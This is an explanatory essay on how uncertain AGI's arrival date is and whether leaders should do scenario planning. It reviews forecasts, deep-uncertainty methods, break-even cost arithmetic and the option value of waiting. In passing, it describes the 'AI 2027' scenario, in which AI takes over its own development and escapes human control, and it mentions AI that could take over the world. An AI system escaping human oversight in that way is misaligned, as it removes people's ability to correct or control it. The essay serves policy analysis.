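# Scenario planning for artificial general intelligence when its arrival date is unknown: is it a duty of leaders?

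## AGI, its disputed arrival date and the call to plan for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. Some forecasters expect something close to it in 2027, many researchers expect it around the middle of the century, and a minority believe it already exists. Since 2023, several economists and security analysts have argued that leaders should plan for it anyway. In this argument, a leader is anyone with authority over an institution's plans and responsibility for the people those plans affect, such as a minister, an agency head, a mayor, a chief executive or a board member. The usual recommendation is scenario planning, in which an institution develops several coherent accounts of how the future could go, treats none of them as a prediction, and chooses or revises its plans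 based on how well they would work across all of them.

### What counts as AGI

The definition above resembles the one in the founding charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same one. The American research organisation RAND published the report, a review of how people forecast AGI and how far to trust the results, in April 2026. The researchers disclose that language models drafted most of the text under human direction. They then checked the facts and citations.

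They list eight definitions in circulation, which differ in what they measure and how much they demand. One compares a machine with a typical worker, another with the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A third scores it against a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability; on that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 got 27 percent and its successor GPT-5, released in 2025, got 57. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could meet an economic definition and still lack the ability to set and pursue its own goals. A system that meets none of the definitions could still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, so a leader who prepares only for AGI's arrival may act too late to address those dangers.

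The forecast date for AGI can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the combined answers of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. These answers seem inconsistent, since a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to deployment, because full automation needs adoption by the economy as well as capability. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire, in which AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption. Much of the gap probably comes from how AI Impacts framed the two questions, and quoting only one of the dates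 gives an incomplete account of the survey's finding.

Deployment does matter elsewhere, and for this Sarma and colleagues offer a more useful tool, a division of AGI's arrival into three stages:

- **Capability.** A system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment.** Widely used products and workplaces take the ability up, before any broad effect on society.
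- **Social transformation.** AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

The gaps between stages can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But adoption can also start quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability stage, while economists mostly forecast the transformation. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

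A forecast can separate a technology's invention from its spread, which economists call diffusion. The blogger Scott Alexander does so in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and even odds that it will actually do half of those jobs less than ten years after reaching that level. Adding the two estimates would put this second stage in the early 2040s, although medians do not strictly add. Which date a leader needs depends on the institution they lead. A security agency has to worry about a dangerous capability before anyone sells it, whereas a labour ministry can watch the job market and will probably have more notice.

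### The dates at the end of 2026

Five sets of forecasts show the current range. AI Impacts published a newer round of its survey in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 poll of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records. The website Metaculus pools its users' predictions. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and escapes human control. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's newest forecast, dated 10 November 2026. The fifth set comes from the heads of the AI laboratories,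 among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose prediction from early 2025 appears in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

| Forecast | Threshold | Central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, published September 2026 (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | No major disruption to science (wording of the 2023 round) |
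| The same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) | The site's own checkable criteria, easier to meet than many definitions | About 2033 | None stated |
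| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 (Gizmodo) | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | None stated |

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered in December 2024, so their 2042 date does not reflect the almost two years of fast progress since. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, which left 1,580 usable answers, and AI Impacts suspects that the sample includes too few people from the leading laboratories, because those companies now publish less. Still, the date for the same threshold has moved earlier in each round, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

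The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The midpoint date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 percent than 50. The definition is also demanding, since a single office profession in which the top tenth of people still outperform the machine would delay the date.

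The AI Futures Project has forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is narrower than AGI because it only has to do AI research. A company could have one while hospitals and courts went on much as before. The group watches for it because AI that improves AI could make everything else arrive sooner. It changed its forecast because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

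The same group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. In January, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, it had postponed its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s. By April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These forecasts concern different milestones, so they don't track a single estimate, but a ministry that had fixed its plans to any one of them would have had to revise those plans within months.

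Other observers accept less of the November forecast. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the METR estimate, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The writer Ramez Naam doubts the trend itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts and benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

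Leaders of AI laboratories still give some of the earliest dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues, writing early in 2026, count some of them among the credible forecasters who expect it within one to four years. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might begin the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. These leaders have products to sell and money to raise, so their forecasts call for caution, but they are still worth considering. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little.

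The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3 percent of them think AGI already exists and 3.9 percent think it is impossible. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The poll is too small to settle much, but it suggests that researchers disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

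### Who calls for planning, and who doubts it

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made an early call to plan for AGI in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) magazine. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) urged policymakers to test their economic and financial policies against three scenarios, ranging from business as usual to AGI within five years, and gave each more than a 10 percent chance. In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five hard problems that AGI would pose for American national security. They left open whether it would arrive in a few years, in a few decades or never. In a RAND interview, Mitre said the consequences would be so large that it is "prudent" to think them through, and that he worried the US government was not well prepared.

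Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the IMF, extended the advice to AI in general in April 2026. According to News Ghana, he said governments should not lock policy into one view of how fast AI spreads or what it can do, and should attend to unlikely but serious outcomes without chasing hype. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also called for planning in July 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers, because nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI research, and a strong feedback effect could fit decades of progress into years. Zvi concludes from the same uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

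Some doubters think the AGI threshold has lost its meaning. Antena 3 reports that Henry Papadatos, director of the French organisation SaferAI, said the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems were narrow and played chess or Go, but says less now that systems are already fairly general. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that other sceptics think talk of doomsday draws attention from the harms AI does now and could produce rules that favour the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, fears centralised control of AI more than an AI takeover. The objections from these sceptics and LeCun concern warnings of catastrophe, and would need further argument to count against a ministry that writes contingency plans.

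### Planning, preparing and acting

Much of the disagreement is about what leaders would do with a scenario. For example, a government might consider one in which AI puts a large part of the workforce out of a job within a year.

*Planning* means that officials work out a response and write down who would qualify for help, which agency would pay it, what law parliament would have to pass and which unemployment figure would trigger the plan. This takes some months of staff time and commits the government to very little.

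*Preparing* means paying for capacity, such as a government benefit system with the records, software and staff to pay millions of new claimants within weeks. This costs much more, and part of the capacity may go unused for years.

*Acting* means restricting AI or deploying it. A tax on automation, for instance, makes it more expensive for firms to replace workers with machines. It changes what firms do from the day it takes effect, and they and their customers pay for it even if AGI never arrives.

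Planning, preparing and acting each need a separate argument. Not knowing when AGI will arrive is a fair reason to write a plan, but it may also be a reason to hesitate over a tax on automation. In practice the three are often proposed together. Korinek asks for expert teams to update scenarios regularly (planning), mentions small basic incomes that a government could later scale up (preparing, for the most part) and suggests tax reforms (acting, if they fall on automation). Mitre is more cautious about acting. He told RAND that a crash programme to build AGI might drive China to race, and that a moratorium might let another country pull ahead, so each would ease one security problem at the risk of worsening another.

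### The argument in outline

The case for a duty to plan rests on five premises:

1. AGI may come within the planning period, that is, the years that an institution's present budgets, laws and investments cover.
2. Being unprepared for it would be very costly.
3. Preparation takes longer than the warning will allow. The lead time, from the decision to prepare until the preparation is ready for use, is longer than the notice leaders will get.
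4. Scenario planning can find steps that are useful to take now, while the date is still unknown.
5. Leaders owe it to those they serve to take such steps.

If all five hold, a leader who waits for forecasters to agree fails in a duty to the people who depend on the institution.

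## What makes uncertainty about the date deep

Leaders can accept that AGI may arrive within their planning period without settling on a date. How they should then plan depends on the kind of uncertainty they face, because only some kinds let them estimate usable odds.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people can measure the odds, from "uncertainty", where they cannot. Throwing a die is a simple example of risk. Nobody knows how the next throw will land, but the six faces are alike, so each has a one in six chance, and anyone can check this by throwing the die a thousand times and counting the results.

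A river has no such symmetry, so hydrologists estimate the odds of a flood from records. If a river has passed a certain level about once a century, they put the chance at 1 percent a year, or about 26 percent over thirty years. A town can use those odds to decide how high to build a flood wall. But they assume that the river will keep behaving as it has, and a new dam or a changing climate can make that assumption false.

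Someone opening an unusual business is worse off than the town. She knows roughly what could happen and that she wants a profit, but she has no record of similar ventures from which to work out the odds. Knight thought most business decisions were like this.

The term "deep uncertainty" covers more than missing odds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, use it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. One of these gaps is enough, so the unusual business might qualify. The arrival date of AGI has all of them:

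- AI researchers disagree about the model. Some expect present methods to reach AGI with more computing power and data, and others think it needs something new.
- They disagree about the probabilities, partly because they disagree about the model.
- People who accept the same forecast can want different things from it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently.

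Forecasters who disagree about how to model AGI's arrival can easily end up decades apart on the date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, used that as a guide to what AGI would need, and projected when AI developers could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to sixfold a year. If it grew fivefold every year, a thousandfold uncertainty about the amount needed would shift the date by a little over four years, but if growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the shift would be about twenty years. Analysts who have put newer trends into models of this kind get central dates around 2030.

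If disagreement makes uncertainty deep, a stubborn minority could make any question deeply uncertain by refusing to accept the evidence. Lempert and colleagues seem to see this problem with the definition, since they allow that scientists can sometimes agree on a probability firmly enough to convince any reasonable person. So it matters whether AGI forecasters disagree because some ignore good evidence or because the evidence is too weak to settle the date.

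### How far to trust a forecast date

By most definitions AGI has not arrived, so a predicted date can be proved wrong only if it has already passed. A forecast of 2040 cannot be checked yet. Even when AGI arrives, one event will be little evidence of whether someone who gave it a 30 percent chance by that year had judged well. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check thousands of such probabilities against whether it rained the next day.

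Forecasters have a mixed record on smaller questions about AI. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI governance, cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. A separate analysis of other AI questions found a better result, a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. Metaculus did better than guessing, but its record on AI was worse than on other subjects. Even a good record on short-term questions might not carry over to AGI, since those questions have clear answers within a year or two.

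Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. The best-known example is the gap between the survey dates for "every task" and "every occupation", but Sarma and colleagues report that even within one definition, a change of framing can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years. Rephrasing the question should not move estimates that far if respondents held them firmly. The AI Impacts researchers drew the same conclusion from their survey, and warned that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

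More information does not reliably lead people to agree. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much argument would help by paying superforecasters and subject experts to persuade one another about threats to human survival. After months of debate and millions of words, the two groups had not converged on the risk from AI. This is only indirect evidence about dates, since the debate was about risk, but it suggests that the disagreement was not a misunderstanding that a few conversations could clear up.

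The well-known finding that experts' predictions of when AI will arrive are indistinguishable from amateurs' should no longer be used as evidence. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew this conclusion from 95 predictions, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning roughly that someone had relied on expert judgement without giving further reasons. The analysis treated this column as a list of experts, though the data didn't record who was an expert. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Sotala confirmed the mistake in a 2016 post, also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The original claim still circulates, and Sarma and colleagues repeated it in 2026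 without the correction.

The predictions do seem to differ by who made them. In a breakdown that Armstrong supplied for Grace's correction, 54 percent of AGI researchers' predictions put its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people outside AI and futurism. Half of the outsiders' predictions put it more than 75 years away, compared with 8 percent of the AGI researchers'. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The breakdown doesn't show which group was right, and people who choose to work on AGI may do so because they already expect it soon.

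Armstrong still saw a tendency, in every group except the outsiders, to choose dates 10 to 25 years away. If forecasters do this whatever the year, the predicted date keeps getting later and is of very little use to a planner. Recent forecasts do not follow that pattern. The Metaculus date was about 2070 in 2020 and has since moved to the early 2030s.

### What the evidence can support

Some of the evidence behind the forecasts is more reliable than the dates they give. Sarma and colleagues rank six signals by how consistent each is and how independent it is of the others, not by how well it predicts a particular date.

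| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs computing power, but that alone may not be enough |
| Investment | High | Markets can be wrong, and bubbles happen |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the people who take part may be biased |
| Performance improving predictably with more computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
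| Specific arrival dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the result a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No agreement across disciplines, and unclear speed of diffusion |

Analysts can measure how fast computing power is growing, but they don't know how much AGI requires, so they can't use that growth rate to calculate when AGI will arrive.

Two of the "high" ratings look generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that the companies investing most are often those predicting the earliest dates, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival. They also note that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If survey respondents, Metaculus users and model builders all react to the same product launches and read the same essays, their agreement is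 weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their forecasts independently.

Even so, people who doubt the early dates have also moved their estimates earlier. In the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that forecasters once called 10 to 20 years a short wait for AGI and now call it a long one. A planner can reasonably conclude that AGI within twenty years is a serious possibility, but the evidence doesn't support choosing a particular year in that period.

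### Whether probabilities are still usable

The standard way to decide under risk is to list what could happen, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Lempert and colleagues accept that this is the only logically consistent method when its assumptions hold, but they think those assumptions fail over the long term. Nobody can know how likely a radical invention or a political upheaval is, and asking experts does not solve this, because they consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. The option with the highest total may also depend on assumptions that turn out to be false.

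They also object that when no evidence can settle a probability, each party to a dispute will tend to choose the number that supports the policy it already wanted. A company seeking subsidies could quote a credible forecaster who expects AGI early, and a finance ministry short of money could quote one who expects it late.

Ord agrees that the date is deeply uncertain but still uses probabilities. In the Forethought essay he argues that people should hold broad "timelines", with the probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume most of the others are mistaken, even though those others are about as likely to be right. Another is that many forecasters' own distributions are broad, which the public misses because reports quote a single year. Every leading estimate from 2023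 that he reviews had an 80 percent interval at least 50 years wide.

Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly from 2029 to 2126. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years.

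Ord's most striking example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom many readers know as the man who predicted AGI in 2027. Ord reports Kokotajlo's forecast, as of early 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The median is later than the most likely year because the probability rises quickly to an early peak and then falls slowly over decades. Although 2028 was the most likely year, Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. A minister who heard "2028" would probably have taken it as a much firmer prediction.

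Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance that the threshold is first met in it |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later terms | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but there is a 65 percent chance that the threshold falls outside it. If a labour agency plans only for that term and schedules a new benefit system to be ready in January 2029, there is a 28 percent chance that the AI arrives before the system is ready. There is also a 37 percent chance that it arrives after January 2033, by which time the agency may have lost the money or the staff and may face a different problem from the one it planned for. Ord expects that by 2035 the technology will have changed a great deal, that other companies may lead the field, and that unemployment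 and public opinion may have changed which policies are possible. Planning only for the most likely term leaves the agency unready for an early arrival and unable to use the extra time if the arrival is late.

Ord warns against two misuses of the uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't, because experts also think it might not. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. He thinks it probably won't until the events have begun, when only the crudest responses will remain.

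A broad distribution is a more honest forecast than a single year, but somebody still has to judge how broad it is and where most of it lies. Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts of several experts is a reasonable approach. Suppose one expert gives a 60 percent chance of AGI by a certain year and another gives 5 percent. If the planner trusts them equally, the mixture gives 32.5 percent. If the planner gives the first expert four-fifths of the weight, it gives 49 percent, and with the weights reversed it gives 16 percent. No track record can settle the weights, so the disagreement that Lempert and colleagues describe recurs when the planner chooses them.

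Doing without probabilities has drawbacks too. If an adviser said in 2026 that AGI might come in five years, in twenty or never, nothing that happened could prove the adviser wrong. Forecasters object that nobody can score scenarios without probabilities, so an institution that relies on them cannot learn which of its advisers have good judgement. Convergence Analysis, which favours scenario planning, concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that the planner then has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. A planner who has refused to discuss probabilities will still make that judgement, but without stating or checking it.

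The complaint that scenarios cannot be scored is fair, but it matters less for the arrival date, because nobody can yet score probabilities for that date either. Planners can meet much of the complaint by using scenarios to identify which earlier developments matter, then asking forecasters about those. For example, forecasters could estimate whether AI will be able to complete a several-week software project by a given date. Their forecasts could be scored once that date passed, and the result would bear on how soon AGI might come. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones like this.

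### What this means for a planner

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that does not begin with a best estimate of the future. A planner who follows it strictly starts by testing each option against many possible arrival dates to find where it fails, without assigning probabilities to those dates. This suits a group whose members would never agree on the odds, because they can still agree that a plan fails if AGI comes before 2030. The method is less useful for dividing a fixed budget between early and late arrival, since any division implies a view of how likely each is.

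A planner can also use a range of probabilities. Lempert and colleagues mention mathematical work on such "imprecise" probabilities, which lets analysts reason about chances without claiming to know them exactly. In the forecasts above, Ord gives about 20 percent for the next five years and Kokotajlo about 50 percent by 2030. Their thresholds differ, but a planner might reasonably work with 20 to 50 percent for AI of this general kind by around the end of 2030. A contingency plan that takes a few months of staff time is probably worth writing at either end of that range. A large permanent payment system might be worth building at 50 percent but not at 20. That decision depends on a number nobody can supply, so the planner can look for a cheaper or more gradual version.

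A single broad distribution like Ord's is the simplest to calculate with, and it suits a single decision-maker dividing money or staff between early and late dates. But it can hide disagreement. If half of an agency's advisers expect AGI around 2028 and the other half around 2060, the average is 2044, which none of them expects.

For most public bodies the range seems the best choice, because it keeps the disagreement visible and shows which decisions depend on the odds. A small organisation without analysts could start without probabilities and lose little, as long as it tests its plans against both early and late dates. None of these approaches would allow a leader to plan for only one arrival year.

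## The argument from unequal costs

A leader who accepts a 20 to 50 percent chance of AGI by around the end of 2030 still has to decide whether that chance justifies spending money on preparation. The usual argument for spending is that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early, so a government should prepare even if AGI probably won't arrive soon. A government that prepares too early pays for things it does not need yet, but one that prepares too late may face mass unemployment with no way to pay the people affected, or a dangerous AI system that nobody on its staff knows how to test.

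### The case for and the case against

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing late with those of preparing early. They think that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, dangerous capabilities could be in use without safeguards, regulation could be confused, and those governments could lose ground to countries with a more coherent strategy. If it does not arrive until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, but it will have been able to use them in the meantime.

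The first objection is that money a ministry spends on a speculative scenario cannot go to a present problem. Rules written too early also do harm. Large firms can afford compliance more easily than start-ups, developers may give up open-source projects, and limits on AI may block its use to defend against attacks. Researchers may also drop ideas that nobody will ever hear about. Sarma and colleagues point out that these losses are spread thinly and appear late, so officials easily underweight them compared with a vivid disaster.

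They recommend looking for steps that are valuable in many scenarios. That is sensible advice, but a finance ministry also needs some arithmetic to judge whether a particular step is worth its price.

### The break-even chance

Suppose that preparing costs 2, in billions of pounds or any other unit. AGI would do 100 of harm to an unprepared country and 60 to a prepared one, so preparation avoids 40. These figures are invented. If *p* is the chance of AGI in the period, an unprepared country expects to lose 100*p*, and a prepared one expects to lose 2 + 60*p*. The two are equal when 40*p* = 2, which makes *p* 5 percent. In general, preparation pays when

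*p* > cost of preparing ÷ harm that preparing avoids.

If the chance of AGI is 20 percent, the country's expected loss is 20 without preparation and 14 with it. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is 2 without preparation and 3.2 with it, so the country would do better to save its money.

The answer depends heavily on the harm. Here the cost stays at 2 throughout:

| Harm if unprepared | Harm if prepared | Harm avoided | Break-even chance |
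|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1 | Never pays |

The break-even chance changes by a factor of 100 between the top row and the third, while the range of 20 to 50 percent for AGI by around 2030 covers a factor of only two and a half. So two ministers who agree about the date can still disagree completely about whether to prepare, and better forecasts of the date would not settle their disagreement.

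In the bottom row, the disaster is enormous, but preparation is still a waste because it prevents almost none of the harm. The case for a programme depends most on how much it would reduce the harm, which can't be shown just by describing how bad AGI could be. This reduction is also the hardest figure to estimate, because nobody has seen how a prepared and an unprepared country each fare when AGI arrives.

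The cost of preparation should be estimated just as carefully. If a rule would avoid 40 in harm and costs 2 to administer, but also stops firms from developing products worth 18, its full cost is 20 and the break-even chance rises from 5 to 50 percent. The break-even chance falls if the preparation is useful without AGI. Suppose a testing team would avoid the same harm and costs 2, but saves 1 by finding faults in today's AI systems. Its net cost is 1, so it breaks even at 2.5 percent. If it saves more than 2, it is worth funding even if AGI is impossible.

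Each addition to a programme also has to pass the test separately. Spending the first 2 reduced the harm from 100 to 60. If spending another 2 reduces it only to 55, the break-even chance for that extra spending is 40 percent. So the argument can justify some preparation without justifying twice as much.

### The value of waiting

The break-even test compares preparing now with never preparing. A government can also wait, learn more and decide later. Economists have shown that waiting can be better than acting at once, even when acting at once would be better than never acting.

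Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the point about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. A planner must decide whether to develop a tract of land now or leave it alone. Nobody can undo the development. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the wild land in future either, but the planner will find out before the next decision. If the planner develops now, that information comes too late to use. If the planner holds off, the choice is still open when it arrives. The option value of holding off is

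E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the expected, or average, value. The first part is what the planner gets on average by choosing after the facts are known, and the second is what the planner gets by choosing on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the choice that looked best before.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar model in their 1994 book on investment, in which a firm decides whether to build a factory when the price of its product may rise or fall. Fisher shows that the two models are mathematically equivalent and that both assume postponing has value only because it brings new information.

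Suppose, with the earlier figures, that the chance of AGI is 20 percent. A government that prepares now has an expected loss of 14. If it could wait until it knew for certain whether AGI was coming, and still prepare in time, it would incur the preparation cost of 2 only if AGI was coming. Its expected loss would then be 20 percent of 62, or 12.4. Waiting would reduce the expected loss by 1.6, most of the cost of preparation, so it would be better than preparing now even though preparing now easily passes the 5 percent test.

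Delay can also do permanent damage, and Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs that damage against the benefit of waiting for more information. In his example, a government can end a source of pollution by spending $2 billion that it can never recover. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and at $10 the policy would not be worth its cost. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion and allows an expected $1.24 billion in damage, so the government should wait.

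Pindyck then assumes that the pollution lasts longer, clearing at 1 percent a year instead of 2. The damage that early action avoids rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should act now. In another variation, he returns the rate to 2 percent but widens the uncertainty, so that the damage is either nothing or $40 a ton, with the same average as before. Waiting becomes much more attractive, because a government that acted at once would regret it more if the pollution proved harmless.

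That last result seems to favour waiting in the case of AGI, because the uncertainty is so wide. But in Pindyck's model, the government learns the true damage after ten years, and emissions stop as soon as it adopts the policy. With AGI, the uncertainty may last until events have begun, as Ord warns, and much of the preparation would need years to take effect.

### When the lead time is longer than the warning

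Suppose a new benefit system takes five years to build, and the government will get one year of clear warning before AGI arrives. If it waits for the warning, the system will be ready four years after AGI, too late to prevent the harm. The expected loss from waiting rises from 12.4 to 20, because the government suffers the full 100 of harm in one case out of five. If it starts now and finishes in time, the expected loss is 14.

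Starting now may also be too late. Ord's forecast gives about one chance in five of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year project begun at the time of his forecast has about a 20 percent chance of missing its deadline. His median date, 2038, is about twelve years after the forecast. The chance therefore rises from 20 percent at five years to 50 percent at twelve. If it rises evenly in between, each year of delay adds a little over 4 percentage points:

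| Years of delay before starting | Chance that AI arrives before the system is ready |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 50% |

If the system would avoid 40 of harm, delaying it by a year adds about 1.7 in expected harm. Apart from a little interest, the delay saves money only if the government learns during that year that it will never need the system, in which case it saves the 2 that the system costs. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of learning this is above about 85 percent. Forecasters are very unlikely to find out that much in a year.

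The lead time also changes the break-even test, which should count only the chance that AGI arrives after the preparation is ready and while it is still usable. A one-in-five chance of AGI within five years is not a reason to start a five-year project, because the project would not be ready in time. On Ord's figures, the case for the project rests on the 30 percent chance that the AI arrives between five and twelve years from now, which is still well above 5 percent, and on later arrivals if the system lasts that long.

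Economists have found that lead times can also weaken the case for waiting when firms invest. In Maoz (2008), *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, greater uncertainty discourages investment when projects are quick to build, but over some range encourages it when they are slow enough. A firm that waits for good news before investing has to wait again while it builds.

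Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, finds an exception. In her model, a firm invests once the expected payoff reaches a threshold. A delay of δ years multiplies that threshold by e^((σκ − μ)δ), where μ is the payoff's expected growth rate and σκ is the amount a cautious investor subtracts from that rate because the odds are unknown. If growth is 10 percent a year and the investor subtracts nothing, a five-year delay lowers the threshold by about 39 percent, so the firm should invest sooner. If the investor subtracts 15 percentage points, the same delay raises the threshold by about 28 percent, so the firm should wait longer.

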